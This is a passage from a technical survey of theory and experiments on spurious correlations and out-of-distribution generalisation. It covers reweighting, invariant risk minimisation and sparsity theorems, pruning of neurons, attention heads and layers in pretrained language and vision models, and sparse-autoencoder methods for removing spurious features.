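A classifier can therefore be robust even when its input features still fully encode the cue. This doesn't mean that the original classifier used gender. As Deng and colleagues point out, a separate classifier can read an attribute whether or not the first one relies on it, and changes in optimisation could also account for part of the drop.

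BFR, in the last row, is their own remedy. During training, it penalises the squared distance between the average features of men and women with the same hair colour, so it needs a gender label for every image. It makes the features more resistant to a new biased layer without removing parts of the network. But after 30 epochs of further ordinary training, group DRO with BFR had a worst-group accuracy of 44.4%, hardly better than without it. BFR did better when combined with last-layer retraining, at 63.5% compared with 43.7%, although the results varied by almost 13 points between runs.

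The same test would be informative for pruned networks, because they differ greatly in how much of the cue they keep. After FFW, a bias head identified background colour with 15.7% accuracy. After BISE, a similar classifier trained on balanced data reached 82.1%, down from 97.6% for the unpruned network. Both subnetworks still recognise digits with at least 96% accuracy. BISE's subnetwork therefore appears to work mainly by using colour less, and a new final layer trained on biased data could probably start using it again.

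## What other theory says about sparsity and generalisation under shift

In the BISE ablation, pruning raised accuracy by 3 points without rebalanced data and by 7 points with it. Theory about large linear models helps to explain the difference. It suggests that a small model relies less on a spurious feature mainly when training also gives bias-conflicting examples more weight.

### How large models memorise the minority

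In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA with a loss that weighted every group equally. The narrowest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit every training example stayed below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. Without this weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every width.

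They explain this with a linear model. Each example has a label y and a cue a, both +1 or −1, and a equals y in bias-aligned examples. The inputs are:

- an invariant feature, normally distributed around y with variance σ_inv²
- a spurious feature, normally distributed around a with variance σ_sp²
- N noise features unrelated to the label, with a total variance of σ_noise².

The model can use the noise features to memorise individual examples. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so a weight along one example's noise vector changes the prediction for that example and hardly any other.

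The theorem assumes that bias-aligned examples make up at least 2000/2001 of the data, that there are at least 100 bias-conflicting ones, and that σ_inv² ≥ 1. The other two variances must be small: σ_sp² ≤ 1/(16 log(100·n_a)) and σ_noise² ≤ n_a/600², where n_a is the number of bias-aligned examples. Then, for large enough N and with high probability,

worst-group error ≥ 2/3.

Reweighted training gives a worst-group error below 1/4 when there are no noise features, σ_inv² = 1, σ_sp² = 0, and data is unlimited at the same 2000:1 ratio.

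The proof starts from the fact that, once a linear model can classify every training example correctly, logistic regression tends towards the same classifier however the groups are weighted. This classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Memorising an example to shift its margin by δ adds about δ²/σ_noise² to the vector's squared length. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the bias-conflicting examples, while one that relies on a noisy invariant feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples.

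Suppose there are 1,000 examples, σ_inv and σ_noise are both 1, and the spurious feature has no noise. If 50 examples are bias-conflicting, the shortest weight vector that uses only the spurious feature has a squared length of about 190, compared with about 460 for the shortest one that uses only the invariant feature. With 200 bias-conflicting examples, the squared lengths are about 640 and 460, so the vector that uses only the invariant feature is shorter. The two lengths are equal when about 13% of the examples are bias-conflicting.

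The theorem itself covers only data with at least 200,000 bias-aligned examples and far more imbalance than Waterbirds, where the ratio of bias-aligned to bias-conflicting examples is about 19:1. It also covers only very large models and the model with no noise features, not the sizes in between.

The result supports pruning to remove the capacity to memorise, which is different from removing the spurious feature. The small model that performs well still has access to the cue, and only the reweighted loss keeps the model from relying on it. Balancing the groups is another remedy. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples until all groups were the same size, keeping 3.4% of CelebA, a large network reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%.

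### Fitting every training example can rule out invariance

Reweighting fails in that theorem because it doesn't change the final classifier. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no training method works if it fits all the training data with a margin, even if it does change the classifier.

Their inputs have the form

x = y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s + noise,

where μ_c is the invariant direction, μ_s is a spurious direction perpendicular to it, and the noise has variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The number θ sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation. The training data come from two environments with N₁ and N₂ examples. In one θ is 1, and in the other it is θ₂. The learner knows which environment each example came from. The robust error of a classifier is its highest error for any θ between −1 and 1.

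A classifier w has normalised margin γ if y⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖ exceeds γ√(σ²d) on every training example. Write N for N₁ + N₂. The theorem says that for any N₁ and N₂ above 65, any γ up to 1/(4√N), any target error ε and any θ₂ > −N₁γ/√(288N₂), there are signal strengths, a dimension and a noise level for which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

1. A two-stage algorithm that doesn't always fit the training data has robust error below ε.
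2. The average of the vectors y·x separates the training data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
3. Every classifier that a learner computes from the data and that has margin γ has robust error of at least 1/2.

With 1,000 examples per environment and the largest allowed γ, θ₂ must be above about −0.01. So the theorem covers a second environment where the cue is uninformative or still agrees with the label, but not one where the cue clearly reverses.

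The proof uses the error at a given θ, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

(⟨w, μ_c⟩ + θ⟨w, μ_s⟩) / (σ‖w‖).

If w responds to μ_s at least as strongly as to μ_c, this quantity is zero or negative at θ = −1, so the error there is at least 50%. To show that w responds this strongly, Wald and colleagues take μ_c and μ_s to be random directions in a very high-dimensional space. Any part of w outside the span of the training examples is then chosen without information about μ_c or μ_s and has almost no effect, so w is in effect a weighted sum of training examples. Separating the data with a margin requires substantial total weight on examples from the θ = 1 environment, all of which contain μ_s.

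Oddly, μ_c itself separates the training data. A good classifier exists, but the data don't distinguish it from bad ones.

The theorem concerns linear classifiers and data chosen to be difficult. In the balanced example above, the proof uses a μ_s whose squared length is more than six times that of μ_c. In this setting, a pruned classifier also fails if it still separates the data with the required margin, regardless of how many weights remain. SFP fits the ColoredObject and SceneObject training images almost perfectly, so any benefit from its pruning there doesn't come from preventing a close fit.

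The proof requires the features to lie along random directions. If each feature were known to occupy a single input coordinate, a learning algorithm could search for a classifier with few non-zero weights, and the theorem would no longer apply.

### Limiting the number of features

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) makes that assumption. In its linear model, the label is a fixed combination of d_inv invariant features plus noise. Each spurious feature equals the label plus noise whose size depends on the environment, and the remaining features are random. A mask Φ selects which of the d features a linear regression may use.

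They first show that IRM fails when there are more features than training examples. The regression can then fit every label exactly, so the loss is zero in every environment. The invariance penalty is also zero, because no environment could do better with its own classifier. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a mask that keeps no invariant features also brings both to zero. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) similarly finds that IRM degenerates to ERM when a model overfits.

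SparseIRM therefore limits the mask to at most K features. According to its theorem, if K = d_inv and each of the two environments has

n > Q₁ + Q₂ ln(d/δ)

examples, where Q₁ and Q₂ are constants, then with probability at least 1 − δ the correct mask has a lower IRM loss than every other mask within the limit. The logarithm makes this a strong claim. With 1,000 features, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five, yet going from a thousand features to a million only doubles ln d.

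Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found errors in the proof, which mixes up losses on the sample with losses on the whole distribution. Their corrected version requires a number of examples per environment that grows as a polynomial in d_inv times log(|E|d/δ), where |E| is the number of environments. The idea is that with unlimited data, every wrong mask within the limit has a higher IRM loss than the correct one, because its spurious features behave differently across environments. With enough examples, the sampling error is smaller than this difference in loss for all masks at once.

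A case with two features shows why both the limit and the IRM penalty matter. Suppose y is the sum of the invariant feature and noise, each with variance 1, and the spurious feature is y plus noise of variance 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. With unlimited data and only one feature allowed, the squared losses in the two environments add up to 2.00 for the invariant feature and 0.36 for the spurious one, so sparsity alone selects the spurious feature. The penalty in Du and Banerjee's analysis measures how much each environment would gain from its own classifier. It is 0.0075 for the spurious feature, so its weight must exceed about 217 before the invariant feature is selected.

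Experiments also suggest that sparsity helps little unless it is combined with another objective. On Colored MNIST with a network 640 units wide, Zhou and colleagues report a test accuracy of 22.6% for ERM, 23.5% for ERM with a sparsity limit, 60.2% for IRM and 73.6% for SparseIRM. A classifier trained on SparseIRM's features could not predict a digit's colour better than chance, while one trained on IRM's features predicted it correctly 89% of the time. On images that join a digit to a photograph, Du and Banerjee likewise found no gain from adding sparsity to ERM.

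Both theorems require the limit to equal the number of invariant features, although Zhou and colleagues say their algorithm isn't sensitive to this choice in practice. Searching every mask is also infeasible, and SparseIRM's practical algorithm instead masks weights inside a network whose final layer remains dense. Du and Banerjee prune the last layer by iterative hard thresholding, which takes a gradient step, keeps the s largest weights and sets the rest to zero. They bound how far this faster method's learned weights can be from the best invariant ones, but do not guarantee that it selects exactly the right features.

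All of this assumes that the features entering the last layer are already separate. It also has the same limits as IRM. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that under certain conditions IRM's original objective minimises the highest risk over all domains. But *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) constructs a non-linear predictor that almost satisfies the IRM penalty in training and behaves like ERM on data far from the training environments.

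### Masks learned on biased data

Park and colleagues motivate DCWP with two theorems about masks on an already trained linear classifier. As in Zhang and colleagues' linear example, the invariant feature always equals the label, and each of D spurious features independently agrees with it with probability p. The weights are fixed. Write α_i for the ratio of the i-th spurious weight to the invariant weight, and π_inv and π_i for the probabilities that the mask keeps each of them. The first theorem gives

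training error ≤ 2·exp(−2(π_inv + (2p − 1)Σα_iπ_i)² / (4Σα_i² + 1)).

At test p is 1/2, so the spurious term disappears:

test error ≤ 2·exp(−2π_inv² / (4Σα_i² + 1)).

Because keeping spurious weights lowers the training bound but not the test bound, Park and colleagues conclude that a mask learned on strongly biased data tends to keep them. They also show that α_i goes to zero with unlimited data and training time, but stays positive if training time is finite.

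The next table compares the bounds with the actual errors for 100 spurious features with p = 0.75 and α_i = 0.1.

| Weights kept | Training bound | Training error | Test bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.000001 | about 0 | 1.34 | 16% |
| Invariant only | 1.34 | 0 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Spurious only | 0.00009 | about 0 | 2 | 50% |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.34 carries no information. The test bound also stays the same when the mask removes every spurious weight, because the denominator contains all the original weights, whether or not the mask keeps them. The actual error falls from 16% to zero. The mask that keeps only the invariant weight makes no training errors, so a search that minimised the actual training error with a small penalty on the number of weights would choose it. The theorem compares upper bounds, and a gap between those doesn't prove a gap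 between the errors.

With a penalty on the number of weights, even the training bound can be better with the invariant feature than with the spurious one. Keeping the invariant weight adds 1 to the bracket in the formula, while keeping one spurious weight adds (2p − 1)α_i. This is 0.05 in the example, so the penalty would remove the spurious weights first. It would remove the invariant weight first only if a spurious weight were more than 1/(2p − 1) times as large, which is 2 times for p = 0.75 and 1.1 times for p = 0.95.

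The second theorem covers modified training data, in which a spurious feature takes the value opposite to the label with probability φ and otherwise follows the original distribution. The factor 2p − 1 in the training bound then becomes 2p(1 − φ) − 1, which reaches zero at φ = 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.75, this means setting a third of the values opposite to the label. Each spurious feature then agrees with the label half the time, as it does at test, so the training and test bounds coincide. The theorem supports DCWP's rebalancing in principle, but it doesn't establish how many different bias-conflicting examples a search needs.

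### When the data cannot show which feature is invariant

DCWP, SFP and Learning from Failure all claim to work without labels for the spurious feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that inputs and labels alone can't settle which feature is spurious. Their example has two ways of generating the same dataset, each with two environments of equal size:

| Invariant feature | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
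|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% |
| Colour | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments |

After pooling, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% in both cases, and the full joint distributions are identical. Any algorithm given only the pooled data must therefore treat the two cases alike, and will be wrong in at least one. By the general theorem, for any pooled distribution with a spurious feature, another process generates the same distribution but has at least part of the old spurious features counting as invariant.

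Lin and colleagues built both versions from coloured digits. EIIL, one of the methods they compare, uses a biased model to infer the environments, then learns an invariant model. The scores are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
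| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Methods without environment labels can still work if an assumption replaces the missing information. Learning from Failure and DCWP assume that a deliberately biased network learns the spurious feature. SFP assumes that a low loss indicates the spurious feature. If colour is the invariant feature and is also easier to learn, SFP will mostly flag images whose colour agrees with the label, and its penalty will then suppress responses to colour, which it should keep.

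In the example above, the share of bias-aligned examples would be enough to identify the spurious feature, because it is 85% if colour is spurious and 75% if shape is. SFP needs this share to set its loss threshold, but doesn't use it to decide which feature to suppress.

ZIN also has a positive theorem about feature masks. It assumes side information Z for each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, and learns a function ρ that divides the examples into environments according to Z. The method looks for the mask and classifier with the lowest loss plus a penalty, while ρ tries to make that penalty as large as possible. The penalty is the amount by which separate classifiers for each environment would beat the shared one. Writing H(Y | ·) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the listed quantities are known, the theorem has two main conditions:

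- For the invariant features X_v and every ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v), so that no division makes the invariant features look unstable.
- For each spurious feature, some ρ lowers the remaining uncertainty by at least a constant C > 0, so that some division exposes it.

Under these conditions and some technical assumptions, the best mask selects exactly the invariant features, provided that the penalty's weight is in a suitable range. The proof shows that including a spurious feature raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, while leaving out an invariant feature reduces accuracy. Lin and colleagues also show, again under technical assumptions, that if either condition fails, some wrong mask does better than the right one.

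Suppose shape is the invariant feature in the example above and Z identifies the environment. Using shape alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label, and using both features leaves 0.51 bits. With both features, using a separate classifier for each environment would reduce the uncertainty by only another 0.012 bits, so the penalty needs a weight of at least about 24 for shape alone to score better than both features.

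A division into environments that depends freely on the label violates the condition on invariant features. It could put each class in its own environment, and then even an invariant feature would seem unstable. An example's loss also depends on its label, so the guarantee usually won't cover environments built from losses. This doesn't prove that loss-based methods fail, since they don't optimise ZIN's objective.

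The CelebA experiment used smiling as the label, gender as the spurious cue and seven other facial attributes as Z. ZIN reached 67.3% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 47.6% for ERM and 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. The theorem covers masks on given features with a flexible classifier on top, but not features that a deep network has yet to learn.

### When the spurious feature is the sparser solution

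Sparsity can harm generalisation even without a distribution shift. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a very wide network with one hidden layer. In lazy training, the neurons' input weights barely change and the prediction uses every neuron. In feature learning, the input weights adapt, and at most about n neurons remain active after training on n examples.

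The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a random function whose smoothness is ν_t. Test error falls as n^(−β), with

β_lazy = min(2(d − 1) + 2, 2ν_t)/(d − 1)

β_feature = min((d − 1) + 3, 2ν_t)/(d − 1).

For d = 5 and a smooth target with ν_t = 5, β is 2.5 for lazy training and 1.75 for feature learning, so ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 316 with lazy training and 56 with feature learning. For a rougher target with ν_t = 2, β is 1 in both cases. The sparse network does worse on smooth targets because it is a sum of fewer functions, each with a sharp kink. The derivation is partly heuristic, but its predictions match simulations.

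Petrini and colleagues also cite cases where feature learning helps, such as a target that depends on only a few input directions. Whether sparsity suits the invariant feature therefore depends on how that feature is spread over the network. In Zhang and colleagues' linear example, the invariant feature was a single input and the spurious information was spread over many, and swapping the two would reverse the conclusion.

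Suppose colour is one input that matches the label 95% of the time in training and 50% at test, shape is 100 inputs that each match it 75% of the time in both, and errors are independent across inputs. The table shows the classifier with the lowest training loss for each limit on the number of inputs it can use.

| Inputs allowed | Best choice in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with shape inputs only |
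|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | Colour and 2 shape inputs | 95% | 50% | 84% |
| 9 | Colour and 8 shape inputs | 98% | 84% | 95% |
| 101 | All | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

The full classifier generalises almost perfectly because its 100 shape inputs easily outweigh colour. With three inputs, the two shape inputs can never outweigh it. A sparsity penalty here gradually removes the invariant shape inputs and keeps the spurious colour input to the end.

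As in the two-feature example, held-out data from the training distribution wouldn't reveal the problem. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower test loss on data like the training set.

### What each theorem guarantees

A linear model with one weight per feature trivially contains a good subnetwork, because a mask can keep the invariant features and drop the rest. None of the theorems below proves that a trained deep network contains one. Most are about finding a good classifier or about its test error.

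| Result | Model | Known or assumed | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Linear | Group labels; at least 2000:1 bias | Test error of a very large model and of a minimal one |
| Wald and colleagues | Linear | Environment labels; features in random directions | Test error of any classifier that fits the data with a margin; finding a good one that doesn't |
| Zhou and colleagues | Linear | Environment labels; number of invariant features | Finding the mask by exhaustive search, with a flawed proof |
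| Du and Banerjee | Linear, on fixed features | Environment labels; number of invariant features; spurious noise that varies between environments | Finding the mask by exhaustive search; error in the weights for a fast method |
| Park and colleagues | Linear, fixed weights | Invariant feature always right; independent spurious features | Upper bounds on training and test error |
| Lin and colleagues, impossibility | Any | Only inputs and labels | Finding the invariant features, which is impossible in general |
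| Lin and colleagues, feature masks | Mask on given features, flexible classifier | Side information that meets both conditions | Finding the mask, if the optimisation succeeds |
| Petrini and colleagues | One very wide hidden layer | Random target of known smoothness | Test error without a distribution shift |

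## Pruning neurons, attention heads and layers of pretrained models

Retraining a model with billions of weights is usually too expensive, but researchers can switch off parts of it without changing the other weights and measure whether accuracy rises. It often does, sometimes by several percentage points. This doesn't show that those parts encoded spurious features, because a part can lower accuracy for other reasons.

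Most of these models are transformers, which turn each word or image patch into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a block of neurons, which processes each position separately. A layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so a model can often keep working without a head, some neurons or a whole layer.

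### Removing the most influential neurons

Ordinary pruning removes the neurons that matter least. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) instead remove some of the neurons that contribute most to a model's answers. They suspect that these neurons often implement behaviours that worked on the training data but cause errors on a new task.

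To measure a neuron's contribution, they use integrated gradients, a technique designed to measure how much each part of an input affects a prediction. Let M(q) be the highest logit that the model gives to any word after question q. The score of a neuron with weights w is

score = w · ∫₀¹ ∂M(q; αw)/∂w dα

where α scales the neuron's weights from zero up to their trained values. If no other neuron changes, this integral equals the highest logit with the neuron minus the highest logit without it. For example, if removing a neuron would lower the highest logit from 12 to 10.5, its score is 1.5. Ali and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum and average the scores over ten questions. Scoring all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B took them 4.7 seconds per question. That is too fast for scaling one neuron at a time, so the real scores are probably only estimates of each neuron's effect.

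A high score doesn't show whether a neuron is helpful or harmful, so the method then searches for the best layer and pruning rate. One layer at a time, it switches off the highest-scoring 5% of neurons, then 10%, and so on up to 40%, and it keeps the single layer and rate with the best accuracy. A model with 32 layers has 256 candidates. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which the scoring doesn't need. The paper describes the data for this step as a held-out validation set, but its experiments use the same ten questions for the search as for the scoring.

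The table shows test accuracy in per cent before and after pruning.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 59.3 → 61.0 | 66.7 → 69.6 | 65.7 → 70.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.7 → 62.7 | 70.2 → 74.6 |
| SST2 (sentiment, two classes) | 88.9 → 92.1 | 88.0 → 92.4 | 87.6 → 90.4 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five classes) | 48.8 → 50.7 | 45.7 → 48.2 | 42.5 → 52.9 |
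| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 75.2 → 82.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| Balanced COPA (likely causes and effects) | 88.8 → 95.2 | 93.2 → 95.4 | 96.8 → 97.4 |

Removing random neurons changed these scores by at most 0.04 points, although it isn't clear whether random pruning used the same search. The choice of questions also mattered little. Across five random draws of ten questions, Llama averaged 82.9% on BoolQ, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

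This stability is surprising, because ten questions are too few to distinguish 256 candidates reliably. A model with a true accuracy of 89% answers all ten correctly 31% of the time, so many candidates could tie for first. In one experiment, Ali and colleagues used only questions that the unpruned Llama already answered correctly. If the search also ran on those questions, no candidate could beat the unpruned model on them, yet BoolQ accuracy rose to 85.3%. Perhaps removing high-scoring neurons helps in many layers, and the search mainly avoids the layers where removing them does damage.

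Questions that the model got wrong were less useful, with a BoolQ accuracy of 79.8%. Ali and colleagues interpret the advantage of correctly answered questions as a sign that the pruned neurons implement shortcuts, much as SFP treats a low loss as a sign of a spurious feature. But they never link a pruned neuron to a known cue, and other explanations fit the results. A neuron that raises every logit equally gets a high score without affecting any answer. A neuron that pushes the model towards "yes" whatever the question would also score highly, and removing it could raise BoolQ accuracy by correcting the balance between the two answers. A better test would use a task with a known cue, such as the negation words in MultiNLI, and check whether pruning helps most on the examples where the cue misleads.

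The gains also depend on labelled examples from the target task, so they come from adaptation rather than OOD generalisation in the strict sense.

Removing a single attention head can have an even larger effect. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed one head at a time from four language models and tested them on 500 maths problems. In one model, removing a head from layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. In the other three, removing one particular head from the first layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. The gains are somewhat inflated because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best head for each subject using the same problems they used to measure the improvement.

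### Removing whole layers

*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) studies when removing layers helps. It uses an existing method, TALE, which needs labelled validation data for the target task. TALE deletes the layer whose removal most improves the validation score, and repeats this until no removal helps.

The cleanest experiment with TALE uses a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch on straight lines. Each prompt contains points from a line y = ax + b, and the model must predict y at a new value of x. In training, a and b lie between −1 and 1. TALE finds no layer worth removing for lines in this range. When a and b lie between −2 and 2, pruning lowers the mean squared error from 0.041 to 0.034. But on the original range, the pruned model has an error of 0.012, about 1,500 times that of the full model.

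The improvement is small compared with the error caused by the shift. With a and b between −10 and 10, pruning reduces the error from about 30.7 to 28.6, while always answering zero would give an error of 44.4. For small shifts, with a and b between −1.5 and 1.5, TALE again removes no layers. Layer removal therefore helps only under some shifts, even in this controlled setting.

Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, on either maths or code. They treated the fine-tuning subject as in-distribution and other tests as OOD. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after pruning.

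| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | 8B model | 120B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH500 (in-distribution) | 87.5 → 87.5 | 94.0 → 94.0 |
| Maths | MMLU | 36.7 → 44.1 | 47.0 → 54.0 |
| Maths | BoolQ | 83.7 → 86.7 | 93.0 → 94.0 |
| Code | Code Alpaca (in-distribution) | 55.0 → 51.0 | 81.0 → 78.0 |
| Code | MMLU maths | 43.0 → 45.4 | 41.0 → 44.6 |
| Code | MMLU high-school computer science | 74.0 → 78.0 | 85.0 → 88.0 |
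| Code | MMLU college computer science | 53.0 → 61.0 | 78.0 → 81.0 |

Pruning raised every OOD score by 1 to 8 points and never raised an in-distribution score. The lower Code Alpaca scores presumably belong to the best pruned models that TALE found.

The MATH500 result for the 8B model is weaker evidence than it looks. The fine-tuning data contained each of the 500 test problems ten times, and training ran for three epochs, so the model had seen each problem 30 times. Removing a layer may simply have disturbed memorised answers. The regression experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it draws new lines for every test.

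Some of the OOD gain may also come from repairing damage done by fine-tuning. Ali and colleagues measured 63.5% on MMLU for the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, while Sharma and colleagues measured 36.7% after fine-tuning on maths. The two scores may not be comparable, because Sharma and colleagues call their test the full MMLU in one place and its maths part in another. If they used the full MMLU, fine-tuning lowered the score by about 27 points and pruning recovered 7 of them.

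### Distances inside the model

Sharma and colleagues explain the gains geometrically. At every layer, they measure the distance between the last word's vector and the vectors for earlier words. In-distribution inputs produce a characteristic profile of distances from layer to layer, and training has fitted the weights to that profile. OOD inputs produce a different profile, and some layers increase the difference. Removing those layers moves the profile back towards the in-distribution one.

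In the regression experiment, lines with a and b between 1 and 2 produced larger distances than the training lines, and pruning reduced these distances. When Sharma and colleagues swapped the training and test ranges, pruning increased the distances, so it doesn't just shrink all vectors. In the 8B maths model, distances for MMLU questions were larger than those for MATH500 from layer 14 onwards, and removing five layers reduced them.

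A further test weakens a layer gradually. If a layer normally turns the vector h into h + Δ(h), the test replaces this with

h + αΔ(h)

where α = 1 is the normal model and α = 0 removes the layer. For one of the layers that TALE removes, MMLU accuracy was:

| α | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36.7% | 37.4% | 37.0% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 38.9% |

Sharma and colleagues call this a steady improvement, although accuracy dips at 0.6. The result is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on deleting the layer. It is little help in determining whether distances are the cause, because a smaller α weakens everything the layer does.

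They also fitted a matrix that approximates the effect of layer 23 and inserted its inverse after that layer. Accuracy on high-school maths questions was 37.5%, compared with 36.0% for the full model and 37.8% with the layer removed. But approximately undoing a layer is almost the same as skipping it, so this result doesn't isolate the role of distances either.

One of their measurements fits the explanation poorly. Layer 3 lengthens vectors by a median factor of 8.5 on religion questions, compared with 1.2 on maths questions. This is their clearest example of a layer that amplifies OOD inputs, but TALE keeps it. TALE does remove layer 25, which lengthens the vectors for religion questions by only 9%.

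This account doesn't involve spurious features. In the regression experiment, the points on a line determine the correct answer in the same way in training and at test, and only the range of lines changes, so there is no misleading cue to remove. Removing a layer that carries a spurious feature should help on bias-conflicting examples and do little for bias-aligned ones, or even harm them, whereas removing a layer that distorts distances should help on any input far enough from the training data. Running TALE on Waterbirds and comparing the groups would be a simple way to tell the two explanations apart.

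### Heads that respond to the background

Work on CLIP comes closer to targeting a known spurious cue. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors for texts such as "a photo of a waterbird". *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) splits the image vector into a sum of contributions from individual attention heads. Its TextSpan algorithm then finds short texts that describe what each head responds to. Once someone has identified the heads that respond to a spurious property, they can set those heads' contributions to zero. On Waterbirds, this weakened the link between the background and the predicted bird. Zeroing a head removes only its direct contribution, so information it has passed to later layers can still affect the result.

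*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) looks for the attention heads responsible for wrong predictions and finds that two kinds are easy to confuse. On Waterbirds, the head with the largest spurious contribution is head 10 in layer 10 when the task is to name the bird, and head 16 in layer 11 when the task is to name the background. The paper concludes that the first head links backgrounds to birds, while the second represents the background itself. TextSpan's descriptions don't show which kind a head is, and removing a head of the second kind erases knowledge of backgrounds.

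This is a drawback in a general-purpose model. Water is a spurious feature for recognising waterbirds in photographs but the invariant feature for recognising lakes. A classifier trained for one task can lose its background features without harm, whereas CLIP has to be usable for both tasks.

The head that links backgrounds to birds responds strongly to patches that show the bird as well as to patches that show the background, so removing it may also remove some evidence about the bird.

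### When neurons mix features

The last-layer retraining example showed that a mask may not be able to separate features that share neurons. Removing a direction, which is a pattern across several neurons, is another way to separate them. Suppose two neurons each respond to both camel shape and sand. The first outputs shape + sand and the second outputs shape − sand. A camel on sand has shape 1 and sand 2, and a camel on grass has shape 1 and sand 0.

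| What remains | Camel on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | 3 and −1 | 1 and 1 |
| First neuron only | 3 | 1 |
| Second neuron only | −1 | 1 |
| Both neurons, with sand subtracted | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Deleting either neuron leaves one that still depends on sand. The last row shows the result of removing the sand direction instead. Sand always adds to the first neuron and subtracts the same amount from the second, so if we know how much sand there is, we can remove its effect from both.

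Sparse autoencoders are a way of finding such directions without labels. In the version described by Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, an encoder turns a vector x from inside the model into a much longer vector h, and a decoder rebuilds x from it:

h = σ(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here σ is a function such as ReLU. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, so the autoencoder has to rebuild x accurately while keeping most entries of h at zero. Each entry of h measures the strength of one internal feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. In the example, one entry would ideally measure shape and another sand. Setting the sand entry to zero would give the last row of the table.

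### Choosing the features to remove by hand

Marks and colleagues apply this idea to spurious features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Their method, Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), asks a person to decide what is spurious:

1. Train a classifier on the biased data, using a language model's internal vectors as its input.
2. Use sparse autoencoders to find the internal features that most affect the classifier's output.
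3. Show a person the texts on which each of these features is active, and ask whether the feature is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the features that remain.

The usual test is Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The task is to recognise a profession, such as nurse or professor, and gender is the spurious cue. A person would keep the influential features that respond to terms from medicine or academia and remove those that respond to the word "he" or to female names. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret the influential neurons in the same way, so for comparison they chose which neurons to remove using balanced data, an advantage that SHIFT did not have.

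The human judgement matters because inputs and labels alone can't show which feature is spurious, as Lin and colleagues proved. Because a person supplies that information, SHIFT could in principle work even if every training example were bias-aligned. The loss-based methods would then have no bias-conflicting examples to find.

The result depends on how well the autoencoder represents the cue. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) compares a general-purpose autoencoder with one specialised for the subject. Removing the gender features gave a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 76.0% with the general autoencoder, and 90.2% and 88.5% with the specialised one. In both cases gender accuracy fell to about 54%, close to chance. However, the comparison replaces the human judge with a search over up to 200 features using balanced data, so it doesn't show how well a person would have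 chosen the features.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. A language model takes the place of the human judge, or a classifier trained to predict gender picks the features. The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

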